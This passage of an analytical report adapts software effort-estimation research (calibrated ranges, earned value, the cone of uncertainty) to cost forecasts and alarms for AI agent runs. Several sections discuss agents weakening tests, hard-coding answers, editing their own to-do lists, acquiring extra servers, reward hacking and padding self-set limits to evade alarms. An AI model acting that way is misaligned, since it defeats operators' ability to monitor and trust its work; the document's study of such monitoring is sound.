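In Connolly and Dean's experiments, splitting a task into parts, rewording the questions, changing their order and training people in estimation all failed to widen the ranges. A procedure designed to draw out generous upper and lower limits did help, but Jørgensen and colleagues report that even then only about 70% of the 98% ranges contained the actual value.

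Jørgensen reversed the question in an experiment with 29 professionals. Half gave 90% ranges in the usual way. The others got limits fixed at 50% and 200% of their own estimate, and gave the probability that the actual effort would fall between them. Over the 30 tasks, this group's average answer was between 71% and 73%, and the actual effort fell within the limits 67% to 73% of the time.

Jørgensen offers two reasons why judging the probability of given limits might be easier than setting 90% limits. A manager who recalls that about one past project in ten exceeded its estimate by more than 50% can give that frequency as the answer, but would need more steps to turn it into a 90% limit. A wide range also doesn't reflect on the estimator, because somebody else set the limits.

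He then tested both questions on 70 real projects at two companies, which assigned the questions at random. On the 47 projects where estimators gave ordinary 90% ranges, the hit rate was 74%. On the other 23, estimators gave the probability that the effort would be more than half the estimate and, separately, the probability that it would be less than double the estimate. Their confidence averaged 88%, and the hit rate was 87%.

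The match is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the limits were fixed and the estimators in the second group had no influence on the hit rate. Anyone who answered "about 90%" every time would have seemed well calibrated. The laboratory result is stronger evidence, because the average answer fell from 83% on the training tasks to just over 70% on the later ones, and the hit rate fell with it. For an alarm set at twice the forecast, the accuracy of the answers about the upper limit alone would be useful, but Jørgensen reports the two limits together.

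The new question also didn't help identify the risky projects. With ordinary ranges, the correlation between range width and the size of the estimation error was 0.26. With the new question, the correlation between confidence and error was equally weak, at −0.26. Correlations in the earlier company projects were also weak, between −0.2 and 0.3. Better questions may therefore correct the average level of confidence, but an operator still won't learn much from the answers about which jobs need wider ranges.

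*Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, by Gruschke and Jørgensen, gives a reason to doubt even the correction. They paid five students and ten professionals to estimate and then write a series of small programs. Before each program, the developers gave the probability that the effort would fall within fixed limits around their estimate, and they learned the result right after finishing. Conditions for learning were close to ideal and the question was the better kind, but most of the developers were overconfident at the start and stayed that way. The few who improved seem to have used an explicit rule rather than intuition, although having a rule was not enough by itself. Two of the three sets of limits were narrower than 50% to 200% of the estimate, and Jørgensen had warned that the advantage of his question might disappear for narrow limits.

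Feedback slowly improves hit rates in some experiments. In Jørgensen's laboratory study, the professionals who gave ordinary ranges learned the actual effort after every estimate, and their hit rate rose from 58% on ten training tasks to 81% on the last ten of the 30 tasks that followed. Jørgensen and Sjøberg's 13 professionals also practiced, got feedback after each task and were reminded partway through that nine out of ten ranges should hold, but their hit rate still ended up at 68%.

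A fixed rule needs no training. The 50% and 200% limits come from a handbook by NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which recommends them for estimates made once the requirements are written, and narrower limits as the work proceeds. If the 20 professionals who looked at the 2,400-hour project had doubled their estimates to get an upper limit, eight of the limits would have been high enough instead of two. The other 12 would still have been too low, because those estimates were less than half the hours the project took.

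### Building the range from past errors

Jørgensen and Sjøberg's method calculates a 90% range using only the estimates and actual effort from past jobs, instead of asking estimators for a range. It divides each job's actual effort by its estimate, then finds the 5th and 95th percentiles of those ratios. Multiplying a new estimate by the two percentiles gives the range. If the percentiles are 0.8 and 2.1, an estimate of 1,000 hours gets a range of 800 to 2,100 hours. The range extends further above the estimate than below it because past overruns were larger than underruns.

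Jørgensen and Sjøberg themselves use the *balanced relative error*, which divides the difference between actual and estimated effort by the smaller of the two. Ratios of 0.8 and 2.1 become −0.25 and 1.1. An estimate three times too high gets an error of the same size as one three times too low, which avoids the bias of the usual relative error. For the percentile method, the choice of measure makes very little difference because both measures put the jobs in the same order.

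They tried it on the 145 projects that Kitchenham and colleagues had collected from one outsourcing company. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the balanced error were −0.76 and 0.51, which would give an estimate of 1,000 hours a range of about 570 to 1,510. To test the method, they sorted the projects into four groups, by size and by how the estimate was made, and predicted each project from the others in its group. The 90% ranges held 85% of the time and the 60% ranges 58% of the time. In a version that assumed normally distributed errors, the 60% ranges were much too wide and held 81% of the time. Most errors were small, but a few very large ones widened the normal curve. Percentiles avoid this problem because a project that ran over by a factor of 280 counts the same as one that ran over by a factor of three if both are beyond the cutoff.

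With the 13 professionals, the method raised the hit rate from 68% to 82% using the same people's estimates, but it also widened the median range from 1.3 times the estimate to 2.8 times. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg lowered the confidence level until the method also had a hit rate of 68%, its median range was 1.7 times the estimate, still wider than the professionals' own. The professionals evidently knew something about the individual tasks that the ratios did not capture. For such comparisons, Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, sensibly proposes looking for the most informative ranges among those that are calibrated. The professionals' ranges were more informative but were not calibrated.

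The 82% can't be confirmed from the appendix to the 2003 paper. The appendix lists 65 ranges that the method supposedly produced at 90% confidence, but only 39 of them (60%) contain the actual effort. The listed ranges are also narrower than the reported median width. They may come from another version of the calculation. The result for the 145 projects is better evidence that the method works.

The number of past jobs also matters. For the first of the five test tasks, each professional had a history of only five errors. Even if six jobs are alike in every relevant respect, the sixth has a one-in-six chance of exceeding the highest ratio among the first five. A percentile of past ratios can give a limit that only one job in twenty will exceed only if there are at least 19 past jobs.

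Above all, the method assumes that the new job's estimate is about as uncertain as the old ones were, which isn't quite the same as assuming that the jobs are the same type of work. In the company that Kitchenham and colleagues studied, the limit that one project in twenty exceeds is about 1.5 times the estimate. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' much more varied collection, it is about 3.6 times. An operator who applied the first company's limit to the second set of projects would have had alarms on more than one project in ten.

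For agents, an operator could have 19 past runs of a common task within a morning. But a new model, a new tool or a change in how the program shortens the context can suddenly alter the costs, and the old ratios of actual to forecast cost then describe a system no longer in use. Correcting the forecast causes a subtler error. If past runs cost 40% more than forecast and the operator raises all new forecasts by 40%, multiplying by the old ratios applies the same increase twice. The upper limit is then too high, and the alarm fails to go off for runs that should trigger it. Jørgensen and Sjøberg's remedy is to shift the old errors so that they average zero before taking the percentiles, which works only if the correction removed the bias.

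## Whether early overruns predict final cost in tracked projects

Some projects report their costs regularly while work is under way, so their records show whether an early overrun lasts. Much of the research uses American defense contracts. In 1967 the Department of Defense set common rules for tracking contractors' costs. These rules later developed into *earned value management*, which compares spending with the work completed as well as with the budget.

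### How earned value works

Suppose a company plans to move ten databases to a new system, one a month, at $100,000 each. The total budget, or *budget at completion* (BAC), is $1,000,000. After four months the team has moved three databases and spent $375,000. Three amounts describe its position:

- *Planned value* (PV) is the budget for the work that the team should have finished by now: four databases, or $400,000.
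- *Earned value* (EV) is the budget for the work that it has actually finished: three databases, or $300,000.
- *Actual cost* (AC) is the amount it has spent: $375,000.

Anyone comparing spending with planned value alone would think the project was $25,000 under budget. In fact it is late, and the three databases have cost $75,000 more than they should have. The *cost performance index* (CPI) measures that overrun:

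CPI = EV / AC = 300,000 / 375,000 = 0.8.

Each dollar has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work. If the other seven databases go the same way, the final cost will be

BAC / CPI = 1,000,000 / 0.8 = $1,250,000.

To finish within the original budget, the team would have to do $700,000 worth of work with the remaining $625,000, an index of 1.12. That is 40% more work per dollar than it has managed so far.

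Christensen and Heise, in *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), give the example of the Navy's A-12 bomber. When the contract was 48% complete, its CPI was 0.76, and they report that it needed a CPI of 1.22 on the remaining work to stay within budget. The formula gives 1.41 for those figures, so the required improvement may have been larger. The government terminated the contract in January 1991, when projected costs were $1 billion above the contract price.

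### Does the index settle down?

BAC/CPI is a good forecast only if the rest of the work is about as efficient as the work so far. Christensen and Heise tested this on 155 defense contracts, chosen by judgment rather than at random, from 44 programs that ranged from ammunition to satellites and ran between 1971 and 1991. They defined percent complete as EV/BAC, and called CPI stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values from there to the end of the contract differed by less than 0.2. CPI was stable from 20% complete in 134 of the 155 contracts.

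Other writers turned this result into a "stability rule", which is stronger than the evidence supports. Christensen and Heise wrote that the index was stable from 20% complete "with a 95 percent confidence interval", but that interval is for the average gap between a contract's highest and lowest values, which was 0.115. About one in seven contracts was not stable, so the 95 percent is not the share of contracts that were. The definition of "stable" is also loose. The database project's index could fall from 0.8 to just above 0.6 and still count as stable, although its projected cost would rise from $1.25 million to almost $1.67 million.

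In 2008, Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael challenged the rule with data from 45 information technology and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia. Their stricter test required the index at 20% completion to be within 0.10 of its final value. In most of the projects, the index stabilized late, often after 80% completion.

*Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015) applied both tests to the same 209 large defense contracts from 1987 to 2012. The table shows the share of contracts that were stable from each point onward, alongside the 1993 results.

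| Study and test | 10% complete | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and Heise: highest and lowest values less than 0.2 apart | 76% | 86% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Petter and colleagues: highest and lowest values at most 0.2 apart | 73% | 83% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Petter and colleagues: within 0.10 of the final value | 40% | 56% | 62% | 69% | 76% |

The 1993 result holds up well when the definition stays the same, but much of it disappears under the stricter test because the index tends to drift in one direction. When Christensen and Heise fitted a trend line to each of 155 contracts, 126 of the lines sloped downward. If a contract's index falls from 0.95 to 0.80, its highest and lowest values are only 0.15 apart, which passes the looser test, but its final value is also 0.15 from its starting value, which fails the stricter one.

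The definition doesn't explain everything, though. At 80% complete, 96% of Petter and colleagues' contracts passed the stricter test, so Henderson and Zwikael's projects do seem to have been less stable. Those projects were small, and a single late piece of work can change a small project's index substantially. Findings from the defense data also conflict. In a 2002 study of 240 contracts, Christensen and Templin found few whose final index differed by more than 0.10 from its value at 20% complete, while Petter and colleagues found only 56% stable by nearly the same test. Petter and colleagues also required each contract to pass at every later checkpoint, which lowers the share, but it is unclear whether this accounts for the whole difference.

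The index may settle earlier or later in other fields. Clayson, Thal and White (2018) found in *Cost performance index stability* that the index for environmental cleanup projects didn't settle until 41% of the way through their duration. That figure measures elapsed time rather than completed work, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

Comparing the projected cost with the final cost is a more practical test. According to *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion*, an article in the Defense Acquisition Research Journal, Christensen found in 1996 that projections based on the CPI came within 10% of the final cost only once contracts were about 50% complete, or 60% for development contracts.

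The downward drift is useful for an early warning because it means early overruns seldom go away. *An analysis of cost overruns on defense acquisition contracts* (Christensen, 1993) cites a Pentagon review of 500 contracts, which observed that a contract was unlikely to recover from an overrun once it was 15% complete. BAC/CPI therefore works better as a minimum for the final cost than as a best guess. The inquiry into the A-12 criticized its program officer for treating that figure as the most the program would cost. An alarm based on a low index would rarely go off for a contract that then finished on budget, but a contract with a good index at 20% complete may still overrun.

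However, the sample of 209 contracts leaves out those whose budgets were replaced partway through. Petter and colleagues removed 165 of these from an initial 822 because a new budget restarts the index. They note that nobody can predict which contracts will get a new budget. Many of the removed contracts were probably in serious trouble, so the stability figures exclude the cases where an early warning would be most useful. The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) recommends asking anyone who claims to have finished within budget which budget they mean. An overrun can disappear in the same way when an agent rewrites its plan halfway through a run.

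### The cone of uncertainty

Forecasts might also improve simply because there is less left to predict. Software managers often draw this as the *cone of uncertainty*, a range of possible error that narrows as a project proceeds. Boehm published the diagram in 1981, and the writer Steve McConnell popularized it in 1996. *The Cone of Uncertainty*, from McConnell's company Construx, puts the error at up to a factor of four in either direction when the project is only an idea, and at about ±25% when roughly 30% of the schedule has passed.

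The original numbers were not measurements. Bossavit's chapter *The Cone of Uncertainty* quotes a footnote in Boehm's book, where Boehm says the ranges "have been determined subjectively". A 1990 paper cited the same section of the book but described the ranges as empirically validated, and McConnell then cited that paper as research.

In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (2006), Todd Little compared estimates of project duration at his employer, the Houston software company Landmark Graphics, with how long the projects took. The data contain 882 estimates from project managers' status reports, about seven for each of 121 completed projects, and include no cancelled projects. The ratios of actual to estimated duration followed a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, and the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout the projects.

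Forecasts of a project's total length can become more accurate as the project proceeds, even if the manager gets no better at predicting the remaining work. Suppose the time remaining can always turn out to be anything from half to double the estimate. A project expected to take 12 months could then take 6 to 24. After ten months, with two more expected, the total could be anywhere from 11 to 14 months. The range for the total has narrowed, but the estimate of the remaining work is as uncertain, proportionally, as it was on the first day. A cost forecast revised during an agent run improves in the same way, because more and more of the total has already been spent.

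Construx defends the cone as a best case that applies to skilled estimators on well-run projects. On a badly controlled project, the cone becomes a "cloud" that lasts until the end. Bossavit, a friend and former colleague of Little's, thinks McConnell began to insist on this condition because of Little's article, and that it leaves the cone with no predictive power. He has a point, because any project whose estimates fail to narrow can be dismissed as badly run. Construx's more useful claim here is that estimates improve when somebody makes a decision that removes a source of variation, such as settling the requirements, and not simply because time passes. An agent that has used 70% of its forecast tokens may be no closer to finding the cause of a bug than it was at 10%.

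### Why spending is not enough

Bossavit also mentions the many projects that stay "90% done" for a very long time. Earned value management can expose them, but only if somebody measures the finished work separately from the spending.

Spending alone can't distinguish a project that is progressing but costing more than planned from one that has stalled. Suppose two projects with budgets of $100,000 have each spent $40,000 and completed $20,000 worth of planned work, so both have an index of 0.5. Each then spends another $40,000, bringing its total to $80,000. One completes another $20,000 worth of work, and its index stays at 0.5. The other completes nothing, and its index drops to 0.25.

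An operator who has no measure of progress can't use spending as a substitute. If a run counts as 60% complete when it has used 60% of its forecast cost, earned value equals actual cost by definition, so the cost performance index is always 1 and can never give a warning.

Even with a good measure of progress, the ordinary index reacts slowly to a stall. If a project is exactly on budget and then stops making progress, the index doesn't fall to 0.9 until the project has spent about another 2% of its budget if it stalled at 20% complete, or about 9% if it stalled at 80%. Christensen and Heise acknowledge that the index is stable largely because it is cumulative, so each new month counts for less.

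An index calculated only from recent work reacts faster but is less stable. When Christensen and Heise calculated the index over three-month periods, it was stable after the halfway point in only 10 of the 155 contracts, and its highest and lowest values were 1.07 apart on average. An alarm based on the three-month index would go off frequently unless its threshold was very low. A very low threshold might still catch runaway runs, since a loop should bring progress close to zero, but it wouldn't catch a gradual decline.

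Progress also has to be measured honestly. The A-12 inquiry found that both the contractor and the government's program manager had supported cost estimates that the facts did not justify. Automatic measures leave less room for wishful thinking. *Reducing estimation uncertainty with continuous assessment* (2010) describes a system that tracks progress with a code-counting tool and adjusts the effort estimate using a later version of COCOMO. But the amount of code can keep growing while the program still doesn't work.

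### Measuring progress in an agent run

Earned value would suit an agent run best when the task consists of many similar parts that a program can check. Suppose an agent has to convert 40 files to a new format, and past runs cost about $0.50 per file, for a budget of $20. After spending $8, the agent has converted 10 files that pass their checks. The run's earned value is $5, its index is 0.63 and its projected cost is $32. The run is expensive, but the agent is making progress. If it then spends another $4 without finishing another file, somebody should look at the log.

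Most tasks don't divide so neatly. When an agent is fixing a bug, the number of tests passed is a good check on whether it has finished but a poor measure of its progress. There may be only one failing test, so the earned value stays at zero until the last few calls, as it would in a stalled run. A large rewrite can even break passing tests before it fixes them. The tests must also be locked, because the agent could otherwise raise its score by weakening them. Even then, it could hard-code the expected answers without solving the problem.

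*Plan items closed* is the closest equivalent to a project's work packages. Coding agents often write a to-do list and tick off the items. But the agent is then reporting its own progress, as a contractor might, and it can add, merge or drop items at any time. An operator could keep the original list and have a separate program check each item before it counts as closed. The items would still need sensible budgets, because "find the cause" and "update the documentation" are one item each, but the first could take nine-tenths of the run.

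A monitoring program can count *new files read* directly from the log, without relying on the agent's opinion of its own work. But the count measures exploration. An agent that has found the right file may need thirty useful calls to fix it without opening another, and an alarm based on the count would flag that as a stall. An agent that is lost in a large code repository can keep opening new files for hours and appear to be making steady progress. The count would be more useful alongside a check for repeated results, since an agent that reads nothing new and keeps getting the same output is probably in a loop.

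None of these measures would detect an agent acquiring resources. Extra servers may even help the agent pass its tests sooner and at a lower recorded cost, which would make its index look excellent.

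## Trials of agent cost forecasts made before a run

An operator who has a forecast before the run can compare spending with it from the first call. In 2026 researchers tested forecasts made either by asking the agent or by running the task once at a cheap setting. Another paper proposed a formula in the tradition of COCOMO.

### Asking the agent for an estimate

Bai and colleagues ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real issue from an open-source project, with tests that check the fix. Every model attempted every task four times in the same agent program, for 16,000 runs in total.

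They also asked each model to predict how many tokens it would need. The agent kept its tools and could read the code and run the existing tests, but it had to submit an estimate instead of a fix. The estimate had to cover input and output tokens, broken down by stages such as reading, debugging and verification, and the prompt included one worked example. Each model made three predictions per task.

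The highest correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in actual use. For most models, correlations were lower for input tokens, which drive the cost. Kimi K2 was the exception, at 0.38.

Every model also tended to predict too few tokens. The shortfall was worst for input tokens, where predictions stayed low and close together even when actual use reached millions. Predictions that vary too little are a bigger problem for an alarm than predictions that are all low by the same factor, which the operator could correct by rescaling. Suppose an agent predicts one million tokens for every task, when small tasks need one million and large tasks need four million. An alarm set at two million would go off on every large task but miss a small task in which the agent gets stuck in a loop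 and uses 1.9 million.

Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the worked example, to check whether its answer of only about 1.27 million tokens had caused the low estimates. Most models then stopped following the instructions reliably, so the results cover only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both models' underestimates got worse, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had evidently helped, which suggests that some of the accuracy in the main test came from the person who wrote the prompt.

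Predictions also cost money. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task itself and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much, but those from Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. With those two models, an operator would spend less by running the task and checking what it cost. The prediction is itself an agent run, so it needs its own spending limit.

The prompt called for a confidence score but not a range, so these estimates have no upper bound to test. When Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for 90% ranges before the run, the actual cost fell within the range 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for TokenCast's ranges.

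### Thirtyfold or twofold

Bai and colleagues report that runs of the same task can differ thirtyfold, but that on average the most expensive run costs about twice as much as the cheapest. To get the twofold figure, they divided the cost of the most expensive of the four runs by the cost of the cheapest for each model and task, then averaged over the 500 tasks. The thirtyfold figure is an extreme, and they don't identify the task or say whether both runs used the same model. If the models differed, part of the gap came from the choice of model rather than chance, because Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. An agent that gives up early in one run can also produce a huge ratio as easily as one that doesn't stop.

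A second study supports the lower figure as the normal case. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 fifteen times on each of 180 combinations of task, wording and thinking effort. The cost of repeats typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If costs are lognormally distributed, about two-thirds of repeats would fall within a factor of 1.34 of the typical cost. The most expensive of four runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and one run in twenty would cost more than 1.6 times the typical amount.

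So for most tasks of this kind, someone who knew the typical cost could set a fairly tight limit. It is harder to set one for the rare runs that an alarm is meant to catch. With a spread of 1.34, a thirtyfold gap among four runs would almost never occur, even in the 4,000 sets of four that Bai and colleagues collected. Unless that gap is between models, either some tasks vary far more than the rest or the costs have a heavy tail. Four runs per task are too few to tell which.

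In both studies, the cost of expensive tasks also varied more in absolute terms. Smékal found that the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost. An alarm should therefore be set at a multiple of the forecast, such as twice the expected cost, rather than a fixed number of dollars above it.

### Running the task once

Smékal also tested a forecast that doesn't rely on the agent's judgment. The study used five SWE-bench Verified tasks, varying the amount of detail in each task description and the model's thinking effort. The method learns from four tasks how these settings affect cost, then predicts the cost of the fifth task at every setting.

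Without a trial run of the fifth task, the median error was 161% and the correlation with actual cost was 0.08, no better than asking the agent. One trial run, costing $0.11, cut the error to 36% and raised the correlation to 0.72. Ten trial runs cut the error to 25%. The first trial helps so much because the typical cost of the five tasks ranged from $0.11 to $1.16, and a new task's cost is hard to predict from the other four.

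An operator would have to multiply the one-trial prediction by 1.9 to cover the average cost at 90% of the settings. Individual runs also vary around those averages. If the errors in the predicted averages and the variation between runs are both roughly lognormal, one run in twenty would exceed a limit of about 2.6 times the prediction.

That would be a usable limit, but the evidence for it comes from one model and five tasks, four of which the model solved at least 98% of the time. On such tasks, the trial run would usually fix the bug, leaving no further run to forecast. The method makes more sense for a job that an operator runs repeatedly, although the operator will soon have records of real runs.

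A run's cost also depends on its settings. Cutting a full description down to a short user story raised the cost by 30% on average, but by only 13% on one task and by 115% on another. Going from low to maximum thinking effort raised the typical cost from $0.12 to $0.56. A team that changes either setting without updating its forecasts could get many false alarms.

### A formula for agent projects

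El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes an Agentic Cost Estimation Model for whole software projects. It adds up the cost of the model's tokens, the time that people spend reviewing and correcting the work, and the infrastructure. For a project of N tasks, the token cost is the sum, over all tasks, of

base tokens × revision factor × context factor × price per token.

The base tokens come from a table of ten kinds of work, such as writing a function or diagnosing a bug, at three levels of complexity. The revision factor is 1 + r·n, where r is the share of outputs that a reviewer or an automatic check rejects, and n is the average number of retries after a rejection. With 30% rejected and 1.5 retries each, the factor is 1.45. The context factor for task i of N is 1 + α·i/N, which rises steadily through the project and reaches 1 + α at the last task.

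Early in a project, when nobody has a list of tasks yet, a planner can replace the table with

base tokens = γ × size,

where size is in function points or a similar measure. This has the same form as COCOMO's equation with an exponent of 1, so doubling the size doubles the base tokens.

The context factor doesn't capture the faster growth that comes from rereading a longer context, because it depends on a task's relative position in the project, i/N, and not on how many tasks came before. With α = 1 and equal tasks, a project of 10 tasks costs 15.5 times the base cost of one task, and a project of 20 costs 30.5 times that base cost, slightly less than double. COCOMO's effort more than doubles when project size doubles, and the tokens read by an agent that keeps its whole context can grow much faster still. A planner could use a larger α for longer projects, but would need records from projects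 of that length to choose it. El-Ramly acknowledges that the linear growth is a simplification.

El-Ramly has not tested the model on any project data, and the worked examples use made-up figures. Each organization has to replace the model's symbolic constants with numbers from a pilot of at least three tasks for each kind of work and level of complexity. Leaving the constants blank is sensible, because Kemerer found that uncalibrated models could be off by several hundred percent at a new company.

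The only starting value El-Ramly suggests is a rough one of three million input tokens and one million output tokens per task. The output figure looks far too high, because it would make output a quarter of all tokens, and output was only 2.7% in Smékal's runs. Overestimating output especially inflates a cost forecast, since providers charge several times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

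Even with good constants, ACEM would predict only an average cost for budgeting. An operator who wanted an alarm would still have to use its past forecast errors to set a range around that average.

### What an expensive run means

Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost to see whether higher spending improved the success rate. The rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then leveled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, the success rate fell at the high end. Extra spending usually did little to improve success, so it is reasonable to investigate it.

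Agents often repeat file views and edits in successful runs too, so the extra ones in the expensive runs may not indicate loops. On the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, around half of the more expensive models' file actions were repeats. An operator who treated every repeat as a loop would therefore investigate many successful runs.

Models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues think the models can't reliably recognize an unsolvable task and stop. That is plausible, but the failed tasks were presumably harder, and hard tasks would take more tokens even if an agent knew when to give up. Nobody labeled the runs as runaway or not, so we can't calculate an alarm's precision from the data.

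SWE-bench Verified includes experts' ratings of how long each task would take a professional developer, and these only weakly matched the tokens used. Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match, was 0.32. Among tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. An operator who used the ratings to judge whether a run was too expensive would find these runs suspicious, even though they might be normal for that agent.

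Smékal's study includes a small, unplanned test of how often an overrun means something is wrong. Smékal first limited runs of the five tasks to 60 turns, which is 1.6 to 5 times the median, depending on the task, and 112 runs reached that limit. When Smékal reran them with a limit of 120 turns, 108 completed successfully. If the 60-turn limit had been an alarm, nearly all of the alarms would probably have been false, though the reruns started from scratch, so a few of the original runs may have been in loops that didn't recur.

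Costs are harder to forecast for longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Across 1,300 runs, the median was 7.6 million tokens, the mean was 27.2 million and the maximum was 877 million. Much of that spread comes from differences between tasks and between agents. With GPT-5.5, the median run used 0.4 million tokens in one agent program and 4.8 million in another, so a forecast has to account for both the program and the model.

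The study by Desai and colleagues included no forecasts, but it supports the finding that expensive runs rarely succeed. They ranked the runs within each task by tokens used, and the lowest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the highest fifth. However, most runs failed no matter how many tokens they used.

Repeated identical tool calls may be a more direct sign of trouble than high cost, and a monitor can count them without a forecast. One run contained 877 in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest streak of identical calls grew, and two other agent programs had similar declines. The other two of the five main programs had no steady decline. Longer runs also have more chances to contain a streak, so the link may partly reflect run length.

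A run can also go wrong cheaply, since an agent that cheats may well finish under budget. The combination of GPT-5.5 and the frugal agent program had the highest rate of *reward hacking*, in which an agent tries to pass the checks without doing the task. Desai and colleagues classified 42 of that combination's failures, and 24 were reward hacking.

### When the watched agent sets the limit

If the agent makes the forecast, it also determines when the alarm goes off. Its estimate may be honestly wrong because it can't foresee its own work, or it may pad the estimate by forecasting more than it expects to need, as people do when they request time on shared computers. An operator will soon notice honest underestimates because they cause false alarms, but padding is harder to notice because it keeps the alarm from going off.

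The forecasting errors found so far look like honest mistakes. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, on a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repairs and a warehouse simulation. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each one to the same model and asked it at each turn to estimate a range for the remaining cost. For every model on every type of task, the ranges were too low more often than too high. In a pilot test on the puzzle and the search task, single-number estimates made at the start of a run also tended to be too low. On the software repairs, the ranges contained the actual remaining cost between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model.

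Agents also overestimate their chances of success, which may help explain the low cost estimates, because a forecast that assumes the first fix will work leaves out the cost of a second. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models that had seen only the description of a command-line task overestimated their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points.

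The bias reverses when models forecast time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds each of 68 short tasks would take them. GPT-5's median estimate was six times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long, but two small open models underestimated. The larger models gave durations that would suit a person, such as minutes for work that took seconds.

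Newer models have a similar bias on longer work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks and found that they mostly overestimated their own running time. The trials in which models forecast their own token use tested earlier models, so it's unclear whether late-2026 models still underestimate it.

An alarm based on an agent's time estimate may therefore go off too rarely, while one based on the same agent's token estimate may go off too often. The difference also suggests that agents in these trials weren't padding their estimates to get extra room, since an agent that routinely did so would presumably pad its token estimates too.

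The agents in both studies had little reason to inflate their estimates, because the estimates never limited their spending. Bai and colleagues' agents gave estimates but never worked under them, and Lin and colleagues recorded their runs before asking for any estimates. An agent that wanted spare resources for some other purpose might inflate its estimate.

Training could also produce padded forecasts without any such purpose. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to forecast cost ranges for the box-pushing puzzle. After training on examples with narrow ranges, the model gave ranges that contained the actual cost only 26% of the time. After training on examples with ranges 1,000 tokens wide, it gave ranges that contained the actual cost more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were off by 170%. A developer who judged forecasts only by how often the ranges contained the actual cost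 would choose the second version, whose limits would be much too loose for a useful alarm.

In their main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked 12.1 times longer on the same task and Fable only 1.9 times longer. In 14 of 158 reviewed Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish and then slept. The instructions asked agents to use the full period, so this wasn't a test of padding. But the results mean that a generous time limit can change how long an agent runs, and that an agent can use up the remaining time without doing any work or setting off an alarm.

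To test directly whether agents inflate their estimates when those estimates become spending limits, researchers could tell half the agents that their estimate will be their limit, tell the other half that nobody will enforce it, and compare the estimates. None of these studies did that. Until one does, an operator who uses self-forecasts could adjust them for past errors but never set the limit above what similar runs have cost. An agent would then gain little by inflating its estimate on familiar tasks. On a new kind of task, with no similar runs for comparison, the operator would still have to rely on the agent's estimate.

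## Trials of agent cost forecasts revised during a run

Once a run is under way, an operator can forecast its cost from the log instead of relying on the agent's guess about an unfamiliar task. The log shows how many calls the agent has made, how fast its context is growing and whether its tests are passing. TokenCast, a method by Ouyang and colleagues, uses this record to make a new forecast after every call without asking a model for an estimate. On coding tasks it makes about 20 forecasts per run, which together take 33 milliseconds.

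### How TokenCast builds a forecast

TokenCast makes forecasts at four points:

- *Before the run*, it predicts the total number of tokens from the task description and the agent's configuration.
- *Before a call*, when the agent program has put the request together but the model hasn't started to reply, it predicts the cost of that call.
- *During a call*, it revises that prediction as the reply appears.
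- *After a call*, it predicts what the rest of the run will use and adds what the run has already spent.

For the forecasts of a whole run, TokenCast divides the run into segments of one or more calls. It describes each segment by three numbers: how many calls it contains (n), how much the context grows from its start to its end (g), and a residual (b). If a segment starts with L tokens of context and uses C tokens in total, then

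b = C − nL.

The term nL covers rereading the starting context at every call. The residual covers the model's output and the rereading of anything added within the segment.

Suppose segment A starts with 10,000 tokens of context, makes 5 calls, adds 8,000 tokens to the context and uses 70,000 tokens. Its residual is 70,000 − 50,000 = 20,000. Segment B therefore starts with 18,000 tokens. It makes 10 calls and uses 250,000 tokens, so its residual is 250,000 − 180,000 = 70,000. When the two segments are joined, the residual is

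b_A + b_B + n_B·g_A = 20,000 + 70,000 + 10 × 8,000 = 170,000.

The last term accounts for each of B's 10 calls rereading the 8,000 tokens that A added. The joined segment has 15 calls and starts with 10,000 tokens of context, so its total cost is 150,000 + 170,000 = 320,000, which matches 70,000 + 250,000.

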